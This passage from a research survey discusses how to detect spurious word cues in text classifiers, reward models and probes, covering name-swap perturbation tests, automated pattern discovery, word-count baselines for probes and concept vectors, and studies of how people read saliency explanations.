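*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traced some of these differences to the language models that the reward models were built on. The researchers compared words for achievement with words for relationships across 54 versions of the question. For positive questions, Llama-based models ranked achievement words such as "success" relatively high, while Gemma-based models did the same for relationship words such as "friends". The original language models' probabilities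 for these words differed in the same way. The difference also appeared when the researchers trained reward models on identical preference data, and it was hard to remove with more training. An auditor who looked only at the preference data would miss this source of bias.

### A token alone and a token in context

Scoring a token alone answers a different question from scoring it in a text. The invented film-review classifier from the second section gives these results for the text "not good film":

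| Word | Score alone | Leave-one-out in the text | Shapley value in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0 | −3 | −1.5 |
| good | +2 | −1 | +0.5 |
| film | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

A check of single tokens would miss "not" completely, although deleting it changes the review's label. It would correctly show that "good" counts as praise by itself, but not that "good" lowers this review's score. The Shapley value of "good" lies between its single-token and deletion scores because it is an average.

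The same problem can affect real audits. The models trained with SecAlign rarely refused texts with trigger words unless security terms were also present, so testing each word alone could make "override" look harmless. The opposite error is also possible, because a detector may classify an isolated token as an attack but not a sentence containing it.

A single token is also an unusual input for a prompt-injection detector, which normally reads whole messages. The test of the reward models was more natural because it included a question that asked for one word. But many tokens are pieces of words or code that no person would give as an answer, and rewards for one-word answers may be weak evidence of how the models judge a paragraph.

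### How much an audit can establish

These audits found plausible confounds in systems that people had trained for real purposes, which tests with planted words alone could not have done. They cannot show how many confounds they missed. Kennedy and colleagues used a linear model to choose their 25 names, so they could have missed a name that only BERT relied on wrongly. Li and Liu built their test around words that were common in attacks, so it could not show whether a detector also reacted to other words, such as the names of programming languages.

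A researcher can be nearly certain that a news article is not hate speech and still not know which word made a classifier flag it. The strongest evidence in these studies comes from changing something and measuring the errors again, as when Kennedy and colleagues deleted the group names. But that required retraining, so the test compared two models and did not show which words the original model relied on.

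Auditors with access to the training data could partly check their word list by adding several made-up group names to the data and training a copy of the classifier on it. Each made-up name would be tied to the hateful class about as strongly as a suspected real name. If the made-up names caused false alarms but were missing from the copy's class ranking, the original classifier's ranking could easily miss real names too. Outside auditors usually can't do this, because companies often keep their training data private.

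## Tests that edit the text, and comparisons with word-only classifiers

Kennedy and colleagues retrained their classifiers after deleting the group names, but a researcher can also keep a classifier as it is and edit only the texts it reads. The researcher changes one word, leaves the rest of the text alone and runs both versions through the classifier. If p is the probability of a class, the shift for one text is

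Δp = p(edited text) − p(original text)

The average shift over many texts measures how much the classifier relies on the word.

Suppose a classifier gives tweets containing "football" an average 40% probability of being abusive, and other tweets 10%. The 30-point gap could come from "football" or from insults that often accompany it. If replacing "football" with "cookery" in the same tweets lowers the average only to 35%, the word itself accounts for about five points of the gap. The other 25 points can't be attributed to "football", because the insults remain in the tweets after the swap.

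Like an attribution score, the shift in the classifier's output depends on what replaces the word. Rewriting the whole sentence allows larger changes but makes it harder to hold everything else fixed.

### Swapping names

Names are easy to edit because one name can usually replace another without breaking the grammar. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, swapped names in the input of a toxicity classifier and a sentiment classifier. On a scale from 0 to 1, the toxicity classifier gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69. The sentiment classifier, whose scale runs from −1 to +1, rated the Rihanna sentence as more negative, giving it −0.60 and the Timberlake sentence −0.30.

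For the main experiment, the researchers took 1,000 comments from each of four sources: Facebook comments on politicians' posts, Facebook comments on other public figures' posts, Reddit, and the fitness site Fitocracy. Every comment contained a pronoun such as "he" or "she", which they replaced with the names of controversial people. They chose these people by how often users had edited their Wikipedia pages. Starting from pronouns avoids using comments that already suit particular names.

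Let f(x) be the score of the original comment x, and f(xₙ) its score with the name n. Prabhakaran and colleagues defined four measures:

- Score sensitivity is the average of f(xₙ) − f(x) over all comments, for one name.
- Score deviation is the standard deviation of f(xₙ) across the names, averaged over the comments.
- Score range is the highest f(xₙ) minus the lowest, averaged over the comments.
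- Label distance is 1 − |A ∩ B|/|A ∪ B|, averaged over the names, where A is the set of comments flagged as toxic with the pronoun and B is the set flagged with the name.

The score range was 0.10 to 0.12 for toxicity and 0.36 to 0.42 for sentiment. The sentiment scale is twice as wide, so the sentiment classifier was less than twice as sensitive to names, even though its raw range was more than three times as large. A range also grows as researchers add names to the list, so the score deviation is better for comparing studies. It was 0.022 to 0.025 for toxicity and 0.070 to 0.083 for sentiment.

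On Reddit comments, some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. Names of politicians and actors tended to score higher than names of musicians and athletes. The names had more influence on comments that otherwise gave little sign of toxicity, with a correlation of −0.48 between a comment's original score and the size of its change.

Label distance ranged from 0.10 to 0.40, depending on the threshold for calling a comment toxic. Prabhakaran and colleagues interpret this as meaning that roughly 10–40% of toxic labels could flip, but the distance also counts comments flagged only with the name. If the classifier flags 100 comments with the pronoun and 100 with the name, and 80 comments are flagged both times, the distance is 1 − 80/120, or 0.33, although only 20% of the original flags have disappeared. Even so, changing this many decisions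 because of a name is a practical problem for a moderation system.

One objection is that names have meaning, so "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get different sentiment scores. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept this for individual sentences but argue that trends over a whole collection still indicate bias. That seems reasonable for most of their comments, where the pronoun only identifies the person under discussion. But the objection is stronger for the list of controversial people than it would be for ordinary names. Repeating the test with invented names would help, since they have no reputation that a classifier could legitimately take into account.

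If a class ranking places "Spielberg" high for favourable reviews, replacing his name with those of little-known directors shows whether the classifier responds to it. Eisenstein's criterion, whether changing the name would change the correct label, helps to decide whether the classifier should respond.

### Finding patterns and testing them automatically

Someone has to supply the list of names to swap, as someone had to supply the words for the attribution penalties. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate this choice with language models. Their main experiment used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI: entailment, contradiction and neutral. The procedure has six steps:

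1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of Python code that is either true or false for any text. This produced 625 candidates.
2. A program removes duplicates, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description. GPT-4o repairs faulty code. After merging patterns that mostly covered the same examples, the researchers had 172 left.
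3. A statistical test finds patterns that go with a label in 70% of the examples. These patterns must pass again on the other 30%. The ten with the best combined score for strength, frequency and precision go forward.
4. The trained classifier reads real examples in which a pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. The pattern goes forward if the classifier predicts that label more often than it does without the pattern.
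5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern and keep the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new version without seeing the intended answer. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
6. A paired t-test compares the classifier's probability for the pattern's label before and after the edit. The pattern counts as used if this probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and the p-value is below 0.01.

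The second check in step 3 guards against chance findings, which are likely when a program tests 172 patterns against three labels. A correction for multiple tests also limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. One complete run cost about $10 in language-model fees.

The strength of a pattern is its odds ratio. For example, when the first sentence of a pair contains "always", "all" or "every" and the second contains "never", "none" or "no", the pair is a contradiction about 83% of the time, so the odds are 0.83/0.17, or 4.9. About a third of the other pairs are contradictions, so their odds are roughly 0.5, and the odds ratio is about 10.

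### Ten patterns in sentence pairs

The table lists the ten patterns and the average shift, in percentage points, in BERT's probability for each pattern's label. Ravuru and Srivastava trained each model three times and reached the same verdicts each time.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Shift in BERT | Counted as used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | both |
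| More than half the words in common | entailment | 3.2 | −13.2 | both |
| Over 40% of the combined vocabulary in common | entailment | 3.1 | −11.4 | both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.6 | −8.6 | both |
| Negation word in the second sentence | contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | both |
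| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | contradiction | 3.4 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | neither |

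BERT used nine of the patterns and RoBERTa six. The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test on both models, while the one with the lowest passed on both. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a model does not necessarily use a strong correlation in the data.

The conclusion is sound, but the last row is weak evidence for it. The pattern is rare, and the test used only 27 edited examples. BERT's average shift was 7.4 points, which is larger than the shifts for two patterns that passed with 75 and 78 examples. With 27 examples, the test had about a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. Every pair in this row also has a negation word in its second sentence, and BERT did use that pattern. "Not shown to be used" would be a safer description than "not used".

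The difference between the two models is better evidence. For the pattern with "there" and "no", both models were tested on the same 78 edited examples. BERT's shift was clear (p = 0.0025) and RoBERTa's was close to zero (p = 0.91). Both models were trained on the same data, so no statistic computed from that data could have predicted the difference. The contrast is weaker for the other two BERT-only patterns, where RoBERTa's p-values were 0.10 and 0.17.

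Faulty edits could also lower the probability. A human reviewer checked 50 of the edited sentence pairs and judged that 45 had kept their label. The other five were borderline, as when "never" became "rarely". If one edit in ten changed the label, and each of these lowered the probability by 70 points, the average would fall by seven points even if the model used no shortcut. RoBERTa's results make this explanation unlikely for the three BERT-only patterns, because a changed label should have affected RoBERTa too. The concern remains for word overlap, because removing shared words means rewriting much of the sentence, which may make the entailment harder to recognise even for a model that doesn't rely on overlap.

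The ten shifts also overlap, because GPT-4o tries to remove all the patterns in an example at once. One edit, to a pair about temples in Nepal, removed four patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that each shift is therefore an upper limit on what its own pattern contributes.

Without a model to test, the procedure can only describe data. The researchers ran the first three steps on RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot responses. In one part of the collection, the names of the school houses in Harry Potter were associated with preferred responses, with an odds ratio of 3.6. They attribute this to noise from one topic. Finding out whether any reward model has learned to favour these names would require testing it on edited responses.

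### Insults and identity words

Ravuru and Srivastava compared their method with pointwise mutual information on toxic comments. They used a version of the Civil Comments data in which annotators had marked mentions of eight identity groups: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. The ten words with the highest mutual information were all insults, and none named a group. Six of the ten patterns from their method contained group names, which together covered every group except male and female.

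A developer who saw only the ten insults might conclude that the data contained no confounds. Insults belong on a list for this class, and they fill all ten places. Group names would appear further down because many harmless comments also mention them, which weakens their link with toxicity. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because one of its patterns can include many words. GPT-4o was also instructed to look for patterns that are not essential to the task, which steers it away from insults.

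All ten patterns passed the editing test on both models. Removing religious words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points, and removing derogatory words such as "idiot" lowered it by 67. As with the sentence pairs, an edit could remove both kinds of words at once, so some of the 43-point drop may come from removing insults. In a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the others, every pattern except interjections still passed on BERT.

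The researchers then used the nine patterns to balance the data and retrained BERT's final layer. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of group and label rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. Balancing by the ten insults gave 64.8%, and an earlier study that used human labels for the groups reported 70.1%. With one alternative training method, however, balancing by the insults did better than balancing by the patterns, at 69.3% compared with 66.0%.

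### Why no sentiment words passed the test

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the procedure to the film-review collections SST2 and IMDB. It found ten patterns in each, all lists of opinion words or phrases, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". Of the 20 patterns, 13 had enough examples for the editing test, and by that test BERT did not use any of them. The average shift was 0.3 points on SST2 and 0.7 on IMDB.

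The researchers expected this result. They believed a working test should reject opinion words, because these words express what the label measures and are not shortcuts. But the test measures whether the output changes when a pattern disappears, not whether the pattern is a shortcut, and we would expect a film-review classifier to use words like "superb".

The edit is the more likely explanation. GPT-4o had to remove the listed words and keep the review favourable, which is easiest to do by substituting other words of praise. Suppose a classifier adds 2 to the class score for each word of praise, so that "a superb and wonderful film" gets a score of 4 and a probability of 98%. Replacing "superb" with "brilliant" changes neither number, which hides the classifier's reliance on "superb". Deleting "superb" reveals that reliance, because the score falls to 2 and the probability to 88%.

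The instructions forbade GPT-4o to substitute unlisted synonyms, but the automatic check looked only for the listed words. In the pair about Nepal, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The edit passed as a removal of negation because "cannot", though plainly a negation, was not on the list. If this happened with a pattern the method was meant to remove, it could easily have happened with praise.

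Removing one group of words from an IMDB review may hardly affect the output, because these reviews average 231 tokens and usually express their opinion several times. Leave-one-out has the same weakness when words duplicate each other.

The toxicity results suggest the same thing. Insults express toxicity much as "superb" expresses praise, yet removing them caused the largest shift. A comment that stays toxic without insults has to be hostile in a less obvious way, whereas praise is easy to rephrase with other common words. The test seems to measure whether a classifier can recognise the same label in different wording.

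Another experiment also suggests that BERT needs the information these words convey. When the researchers erased the directions linked to the sentiment patterns from BERT's internal representation, accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. They consider this a much coarser change than removing words, and it may well have erased other information about sentiment. Still, the drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that BERT has learned to ignore opinion words. The sentiment tests used one model, trained once.

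A better test for opinion words would replace them with neutral ones, such as "superb" with "recent", even though this may change the correct label. The test would measure how much the classifier relies on those words, and a person could then decide whether that reliance is legitimate.

Ravuru and Srivastava also acknowledge that a pattern must fit into a line of code, which generally puts biases of topic and style outside the method. A list of religious words or football terms can still serve as a rough test for a topic, but the method would miss a classifier's response to a sporting tone that doesn't depend on any particular word. They also accept that no rewrite can hold every other property of a text fixed.

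### Word counts as a baseline for probes

Misleading words also affect probes, a newer kind of text classifier. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that takes a language model's activations as input. Activations are the lists of numbers the language model computes for each token. Researchers train probes to detect properties such as deception or whether a request needs outside information. High accuracy can suggest that the language model represents the property itself, but it can also arise because the two classes use different words, since activations contain plenty of information about words.

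The simplest check is to train a bag-of-words classifier on the same texts and labels. If it separates the classes as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy does not show that the probe detected anything beyond vocabulary. The probe may still have used other evidence that leads to the same answers. To tell whether it did, researchers need texts whose words are typical of the wrong class.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, built such texts for probes that detect whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. The probes use the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. A prediction counts as correct only if all three yes/no answers are right, which would happen 12.5% of the time by guessing.

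The researchers trained the probes and the baselines on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920 ordinary requests and 220 misleading ones. One misleading request says how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists, then asks for that number. The title suggests a need to look up live data, but the answer is already in the request.

| Classifier | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
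| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Words and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

On ordinary requests, a classifier using only word counts came within 11 points of the probe, so an accuracy of 94% is less impressive than it sounds. The gap doubled on misleading requests, which is good evidence that the probe had access to more than word counts. Probes on three other language models gave similar results, between 58% and 62%. The sentence embeddings come from a separate pre-trained model, so general training on text does not by itself explain the probe's advantage.

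Misleading words still lowered the probe's accuracy by 34 points, compared with 45 for word counts. The probe did best at recognising requests that change something, and was right 97% of the time when the misleading wording concerned that question. It was right only 67% of the time on the question about calculation. GPT-5 wrote the misleading requests and another language model screened them. Choo and colleagues describe the set as a targeted stress test, and say their experiments do not show whether a model, when choosing a tool, uses the information the probe detects.

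### Paired stories and masked words

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) made a similar check on concept vectors. A concept vector is the average activation on texts that express a concept minus the average on texts that express its opposite, and its direction serves as a detector. The researchers covered 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as admitting and hiding an error, using about two million stories written by two language models. The stories came in matched pairs with the same characters and situation, which should remove many confounds.

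The matching did not equalise the vocabulary. "Sorry" occurred in 39 of the 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none about hiding one. To measure such differences, Scherbakov and colleagues calculated the same kind of difference vector from TF-IDF values alone and tested it on stories not used to calculate it. They measured separation as the probability that a random story from one side scores higher than a random story from the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

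The median for word counts was 0.986. For concept vectors from three language models, each based on 128 stories per side, it was between 0.985 and 0.997. The two tests differ because the second mixed five languages, but word counts left little room for improvement. Sorting these stories well is therefore almost no evidence that a vector represents a concept.

Removing the 107 most common function words lowered the median only to 0.984, so these words were not responsible for the high median. The hardest pairs for word counts included egoism and altruism, at 0.719, and truthfulness and lying, at 0.834. The stories on the two sides of such pairs use similar words but differ in meaning, so these pairs would test concept vectors better than the average pair.

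The researchers next tested whether the vectors depended on a few distinctive words. For ten pairs, they replaced the 30 most distinctive words of each side with general nouns such as "thing" and "place". They then recalculated the vectors for Qwen3-8B and measured the cosine between the old and new vectors, which is 1 if the direction is unchanged. The cosine was 0.94 to 0.98 for eight pairs, 0.91 for universalism and 0.78 for a concept called utilitarian push. When they replaced 60 other words instead, the cosine was at least 0.98 in every case.

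Scherbakov and colleagues infer that most of the vectors capture the concept and not just its typical vocabulary. The experiment rules out dependence on a handful of words. But each side had 200 stories of several hundred words each, so masking 60 words leaves thousands of others, and word counts might still separate the masked stories almost perfectly. Rerunning the word-only test after masking would have settled this. If its score had dropped to near 0.5 while the vectors kept their direction, that would be strong evidence that the vectors capture concepts.

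Another of their results suggests that vocabulary does shape the vectors. A vector's direction took more stories to settle when the word frequencies on the two sides were more similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 in all three models.

Adding a vector to a model's activations tests the vector's link with the concept more directly, because it changes the model's computation. The responses tended to express the concept more strongly, according to ratings by another language model, and to contain more of the concept's typical words. In a test of 20 pairs on Qwen3-8B, the share of these words rose from 1.9% to 4.0% at the highest strength. Pairs with larger increases tended to get better ratings, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, so the extra words do not fully account for the effect.

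### Tracing a probe's decision to its words

A linear probe also allows researchers to divide its decision among the tokens. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, did this for probes that identify how two people or things are related, for instance as parent and child. The probes read the contributions of individual attention heads. Each contribution is a sum over the earlier tokens, and the probe multiplies it by fixed weights, so the score splits exactly into one part per token:

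score of token j = Σ wₘ × (contribution of token j to feature m)

The sum runs over the probe's features, and wₘ is the probe's weight for the predicted relation minus a weighted average of its weights for the other relations. The best probes chose the correct relation out of five about 91% of the time, with five training examples of each relation.

Popovič and Färber used these token scores to look for lexical shortcuts. They conclude that the probes do not rely mainly on lexical cues, because only a small fraction of the probes' errors fitted that explanation. But counting errors misses shortcuts that lead to correct answers. One of their example sentences describes a woman as the wife of an actor and the "mother of" someone whose name the model must fill in. A probe could correctly name the relation between the actor and that person just by reacting to "mother". They also found that probes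 were more precise for relations whose examples had similar wording, so lexical cues may still have some influence.

Comparing the probe with word counts covers both correct answers and errors, and changing "mother of" to "guardian of" would test one cue directly. Both results would apply only to the probe. Popovič and Färber point out that the token scores explain the probe's decision and not the language model's computation, so a probe may react to "mother" even if the model fills in the name in another way.

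## Studies of people who read the explanations

A correct list of words is of little use if the reader overlooks the misleading ones. The best-known evidence that readers can spot them comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who used LIME to explain a newsgroup classifier.

### The newsgroup classifier

The classifier was right on 94% of the posts held back from training, but on only 57.3% of the web pages about Christianity and atheism that Ribeiro and colleagues collected. They collected 819 pages on each subject, so guessing would have given 50%.

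The posts contained clues that the web pages lacked, such as the header word "Posting", which occurred almost only in atheist posts. Without the headers, the classifier relied on the names of frequent posters, such as "Keith". The researchers deleted many of these features from the training data and trained a new classifier of the same kind. It was less accurate on newsgroup posts (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%). A developer who compared only the accuracy on held-out posts would have chosen the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

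A 2016 blog post on *LIME* describes a test in which words were deleted from one message classified by a random forest with 92.4% accuracy. Deleting the header words "Host" and "NNTP" lowered the predicted probability of atheism from 57% to about 31%, the drop expected from LIME's scores of 0.14 and 0.12 for the two words. LIME's explanation was correct for this message, and the classifier was at fault for relying on header words.

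People may not notice the problem from the posts alone. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study whose participants missed it even after seeing many of a classifier's mistakes.

### Two experiments with crowd workers

In the first experiment, crowd workers chose which of the two classifiers would do better in the real world. They saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six posts, with at most six words per explanation. Of the four groups of 100 people, two saw LIME explanations and two saw explanations from a simpler method that deletes the most influential words until the label changes. For each method, one group saw random posts and the other saw posts selected by SP-LIME's procedure.

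All four groups were good at identifying the cleaned classifier. People did better with LIME than with the simpler method, and much better with selected posts than with random ones. Most said they had chosen the classifier that used more meaningful words.

The second experiment started with the worse classifier. Ten people each saw explanations of ten posts, with ten words per explanation, and marked words for removal. The researchers retrained the classifier once for each person. Five new people then did the same for each of the ten resulting classifiers, producing 50 more, and a third round produced 250. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the participants did not know those pages existed. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average.

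After three rounds, people had removed an average of 200 words per path when SP-LIME selected the posts, and 157 when the posts were selected at random. SP-LIME also led to higher accuracy. Of the 200 words, 174 were chosen by at least half of the people, and 68 by all of them.

Success was likely on this dataset because even people who don't understand machine learning can see that "Posting", "Host" and "Re" have nothing to do with belief in God. The experiments also had no comparison group that saw a list based on word counts. Pointwise mutual information would have found "Posting" without a classifier, because the word is so closely tied to one class. People can clearly clean up this dataset, but they may not need attribution scores to do it.

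Ribeiro and colleagues ran a smaller test with 27 graduate students and professors who knew about machine learning. They deliberately trained an image classifier on photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, had snow behind it. Before seeing explanations, 12 participants mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and only 3 trusted it. The experiment had no control group, so a second look at the photographs might have helped even without explanations. Snow, like an email header, is also easy to recognise as irrelevant.

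### Misleading words that look reasonable

A confound is harder to spot when it seems to fit the label. In the Swedish parliament study, "employment tax credit" ranked high for the Moderates. This sounds like a real difference in policy, but it could also reflect the years when parliament was debating the credit, or one politician who often spoke about it. Words with two meanings can also hide a confound. Wang and Culotta treat "animated" as a spurious sign of praise in film reviews because it often names a type of film. A reader might take it to mean "lively" and think it is real praise.

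*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) tested obvious and less obvious confounds with the same procedure. The convolutional networks had 30 internal features, each of which responded to certain short phrases. A word cloud showed the phrases that activated a feature most strongly, and ten crowd workers chose the class it fitted or said it could be either. If the majority disagreed with the network's use of a feature, the researchers switched that feature off and retrained the final layer.

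On the newsgroup posts, the workers' answers switched off about 14 of the 30 features. F1 fell slightly on the posts, from 0.853 to 0.828, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on Ribeiro and colleagues' web pages. The word clouds for atheism had prominently shown names such as "Keith", "Gregg" and "Schneider", which the workers could easily reject.

Another network classified short biographies as describing a surgeon or a nurse. It could use gender as a shortcut, because both occupations were gender-imbalanced in the data. The instructions firmly told the workers not to treat gendered words as evidence. Their answers led to about 11 features being switched off, and the gap in error rates between women and men fell from 25 to 16 percentage points for surgeons misclassified as nurses, and from 34 to 15 for nurses misclassified as surgeons. But the workers mostly kept features that combined gender with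 occupation, such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students". When one person switched off every feature with prominent gendered phrases, the gaps narrowed further.

The workers' choices increased the gender bias on a version of the tweet collection in which "football" marked abuse. The workers kept features that responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are abusive but also mention women. Switching off other features probably made the network depend more on the ones they kept. The stricter rule reduced the bias on the tweets, but it switched off 18 of the 30 features and lowered the F1 score by about 4%.

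The survey *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021) found that most studies of debugging text classifiers ask people which of the highlighted words are relevant. That question works well for "Keith" but badly for "these girls are terrible". People who see influential training texts instead of words have the difficult task of working out what those texts have in common. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), nine graduate students looked for cues that the researchers had inserted into film reviews. When the students saw only influential training texts, they mostly gave up early.

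Experts can also disagree about what counts as misleading. In *DISCO*, Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024) searched for phrases that push a classifier towards one label even in texts it is otherwise undecided about. Four machine learning developers then judged whether each phrase was a wrong reason for the label. Fleiss' kappa measures their agreement, with 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 1 for a reading-comprehension dataset, where some of the phrases were only punctuation, but −0.04 for one film-review classifier. That classifier treated "n't" as a sign of an unfavourable review, which is often right but fails for "wasn't bad". The high agreement between Wang and Culotta's annotators may not extend to fragments like this.

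### Choosing between classifiers without an obvious flaw

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, also asked people to choose the better of two classifiers, but used pairs without an obvious flaw like the email headers. For Amazon product reviews, the worse classifier had trained for one pass through the data instead of eight. For abstracts of scientific papers, it had learned to recognise computer science, mathematics and physics from one narrow subfield of each. In both cases, the worse classifier's F1 score was nine points lower.

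Participants saw up to three highlighted words or phrases from each classifier and chose the classifier that seemed more reasonable. A correct answer scored 1 if the participant was confident and 0.5 otherwise, and a wrong answer scored −1 or −0.5, so guessing would average zero. In a separate task with the same scoring, participants saw only the words selected from a text and guessed which class a good classifier had predicted. Across all tasks, 367 people worked on the reviews and 121 on the abstracts.

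| Method | Better classifier, reviews | Better classifier, abstracts | Predicted class, reviews | Predicted class, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| LIME | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, phrases | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 |

Grad-CAM-Text uses gradients to score the phrases a convolutional network detects. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the class score backwards through the network. On the reviews, none of the methods was significantly better than random highlights at showing readers which classifier was worse. Layer-wise relevance propagation helped somewhat on the abstracts, mainly when both classifiers were right.

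The words LIME highlighted made it easy for people to guess the predicted class, even when the prediction was wrong, but did not help them identify the worse classifier. An explanation can therefore look sensible even when the classifier is poor. This experiment is not exactly comparable to Ribeiro and colleagues' because their participants saw six posts before choosing, while these participants judged one text at a time. When two explanations made about equal sense, people also tended to prefer the one with more highlighted text.

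### How readers misjudge highlighted words

Many tools colour the words in a text, using stronger colours for higher scores. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people read these colours correctly. They showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from reviews and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each was to the model. The colours were random, so a word's meaning and length gave no information about its score.

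Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and were lower in long sentences. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings too, which suggests that people mixed their own sense of a word's importance with the importance the model gave it. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would be important. Readers like this would underestimate how much a classifier relied on punctuation or stop words.

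The researchers repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 people and real scores from integrated gradients. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. Replacing the colours with a bar chart removed this effect. Adjusting the colours to correct for the expected errors stopped the ratings from drifting during the session but produced a different bias for word length.

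*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) analysed how 64 people shown random scores and 36 shown SHAP scores rated words in 150 Wikipedia sentences. With random scores, a strongly coloured word on the left could raise the rating of the next word if the two formed a phrase, as in "New York". Unrelated neighbours had the opposite effect. With SHAP scores, neighbours also affected the ratings, but the roles of the left and right neighbours were different. Word length, capitalisation and grammatical role again affected the ratings.

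In a coloured review, "Spielberg" could therefore seem more important after a strongly coloured "Steven" than after a strongly coloured "dull". A plain ranked list avoids this because it shows the words outside their sentences. A word cloud may bring back the effect of word length, since a long word takes up more space than a short one in the same font size.

### Whether approval says anything about the scores

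Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation applies to these studies too. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes a clear example from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study of fake reviews in which highlighted words increased people's trust in the machine's predictions even when the highlights were random.

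A method's disagreement with readers is equally weak evidence against it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that methods with good scores on automatic tests often fail to pick the words that people mark as evidence. The method may be wrong, or the classifier may use different evidence than people do.

Several recent studies still rely on readers' opinions or agreement. In *CafGa* (2025), participants built their own explanations with a new tool. Other participants then saw ten sets of three explanations, one built with the tool and two generated automatically, and chose the most helpful in each set. This measures preference, and people might prefer an explanation because it hides an awkward word. In *XAM* (2025), three graduate students used an interactive tool to study a model that identifies authors. The style features they selected overlapped by 38%, compared with 3% for ordinary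 explanations. The paper reasonably treats this only as evidence of plausibility, since three people can agree on a wrong account of a model.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) asked people to give feedback on the words highlighted by a program that classified passages from computer science and history textbooks, mainly to study how giving feedback changed their perception of the program. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) goes further by removing the concepts that people reject and retraining the model. But its six sessions with computer science students used image classifiers, and image concepts may be easier to judge than words.

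Reader studies are more informative when they measure what people can do with an explanation, but the task must leave people something to learn from it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments and estimated how much the explanations could add to what participants already knew. For sentiment, they could add almost nothing in most conditions, probably because people already know that "dull" is a criticism. For detecting deceptive reviews, the explanations had moderate potential.

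### Testing readers against the classifier

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) also used deceptive reviews. People can tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones only about 60% of the time, so they have few expectations about which words matter. A fine-tuned BERT was right 89.8% of the time.

The 173 participants first guessed the classifier's prediction for each review. They then had three minutes to lower the classifier's confidence by editing the text without changing the hotel experience it described. For example, they could change "My husband and I" to "We". They saw the classifier's response to every edit. Explanations were available for 20 practice reviews but not for 10 test reviews. The table gives the test results for BERT.

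| Explanation during practice | Predictions reversed | Average drop in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Highlights from a linear imitation of BERT | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| The same highlights plus two word lists | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

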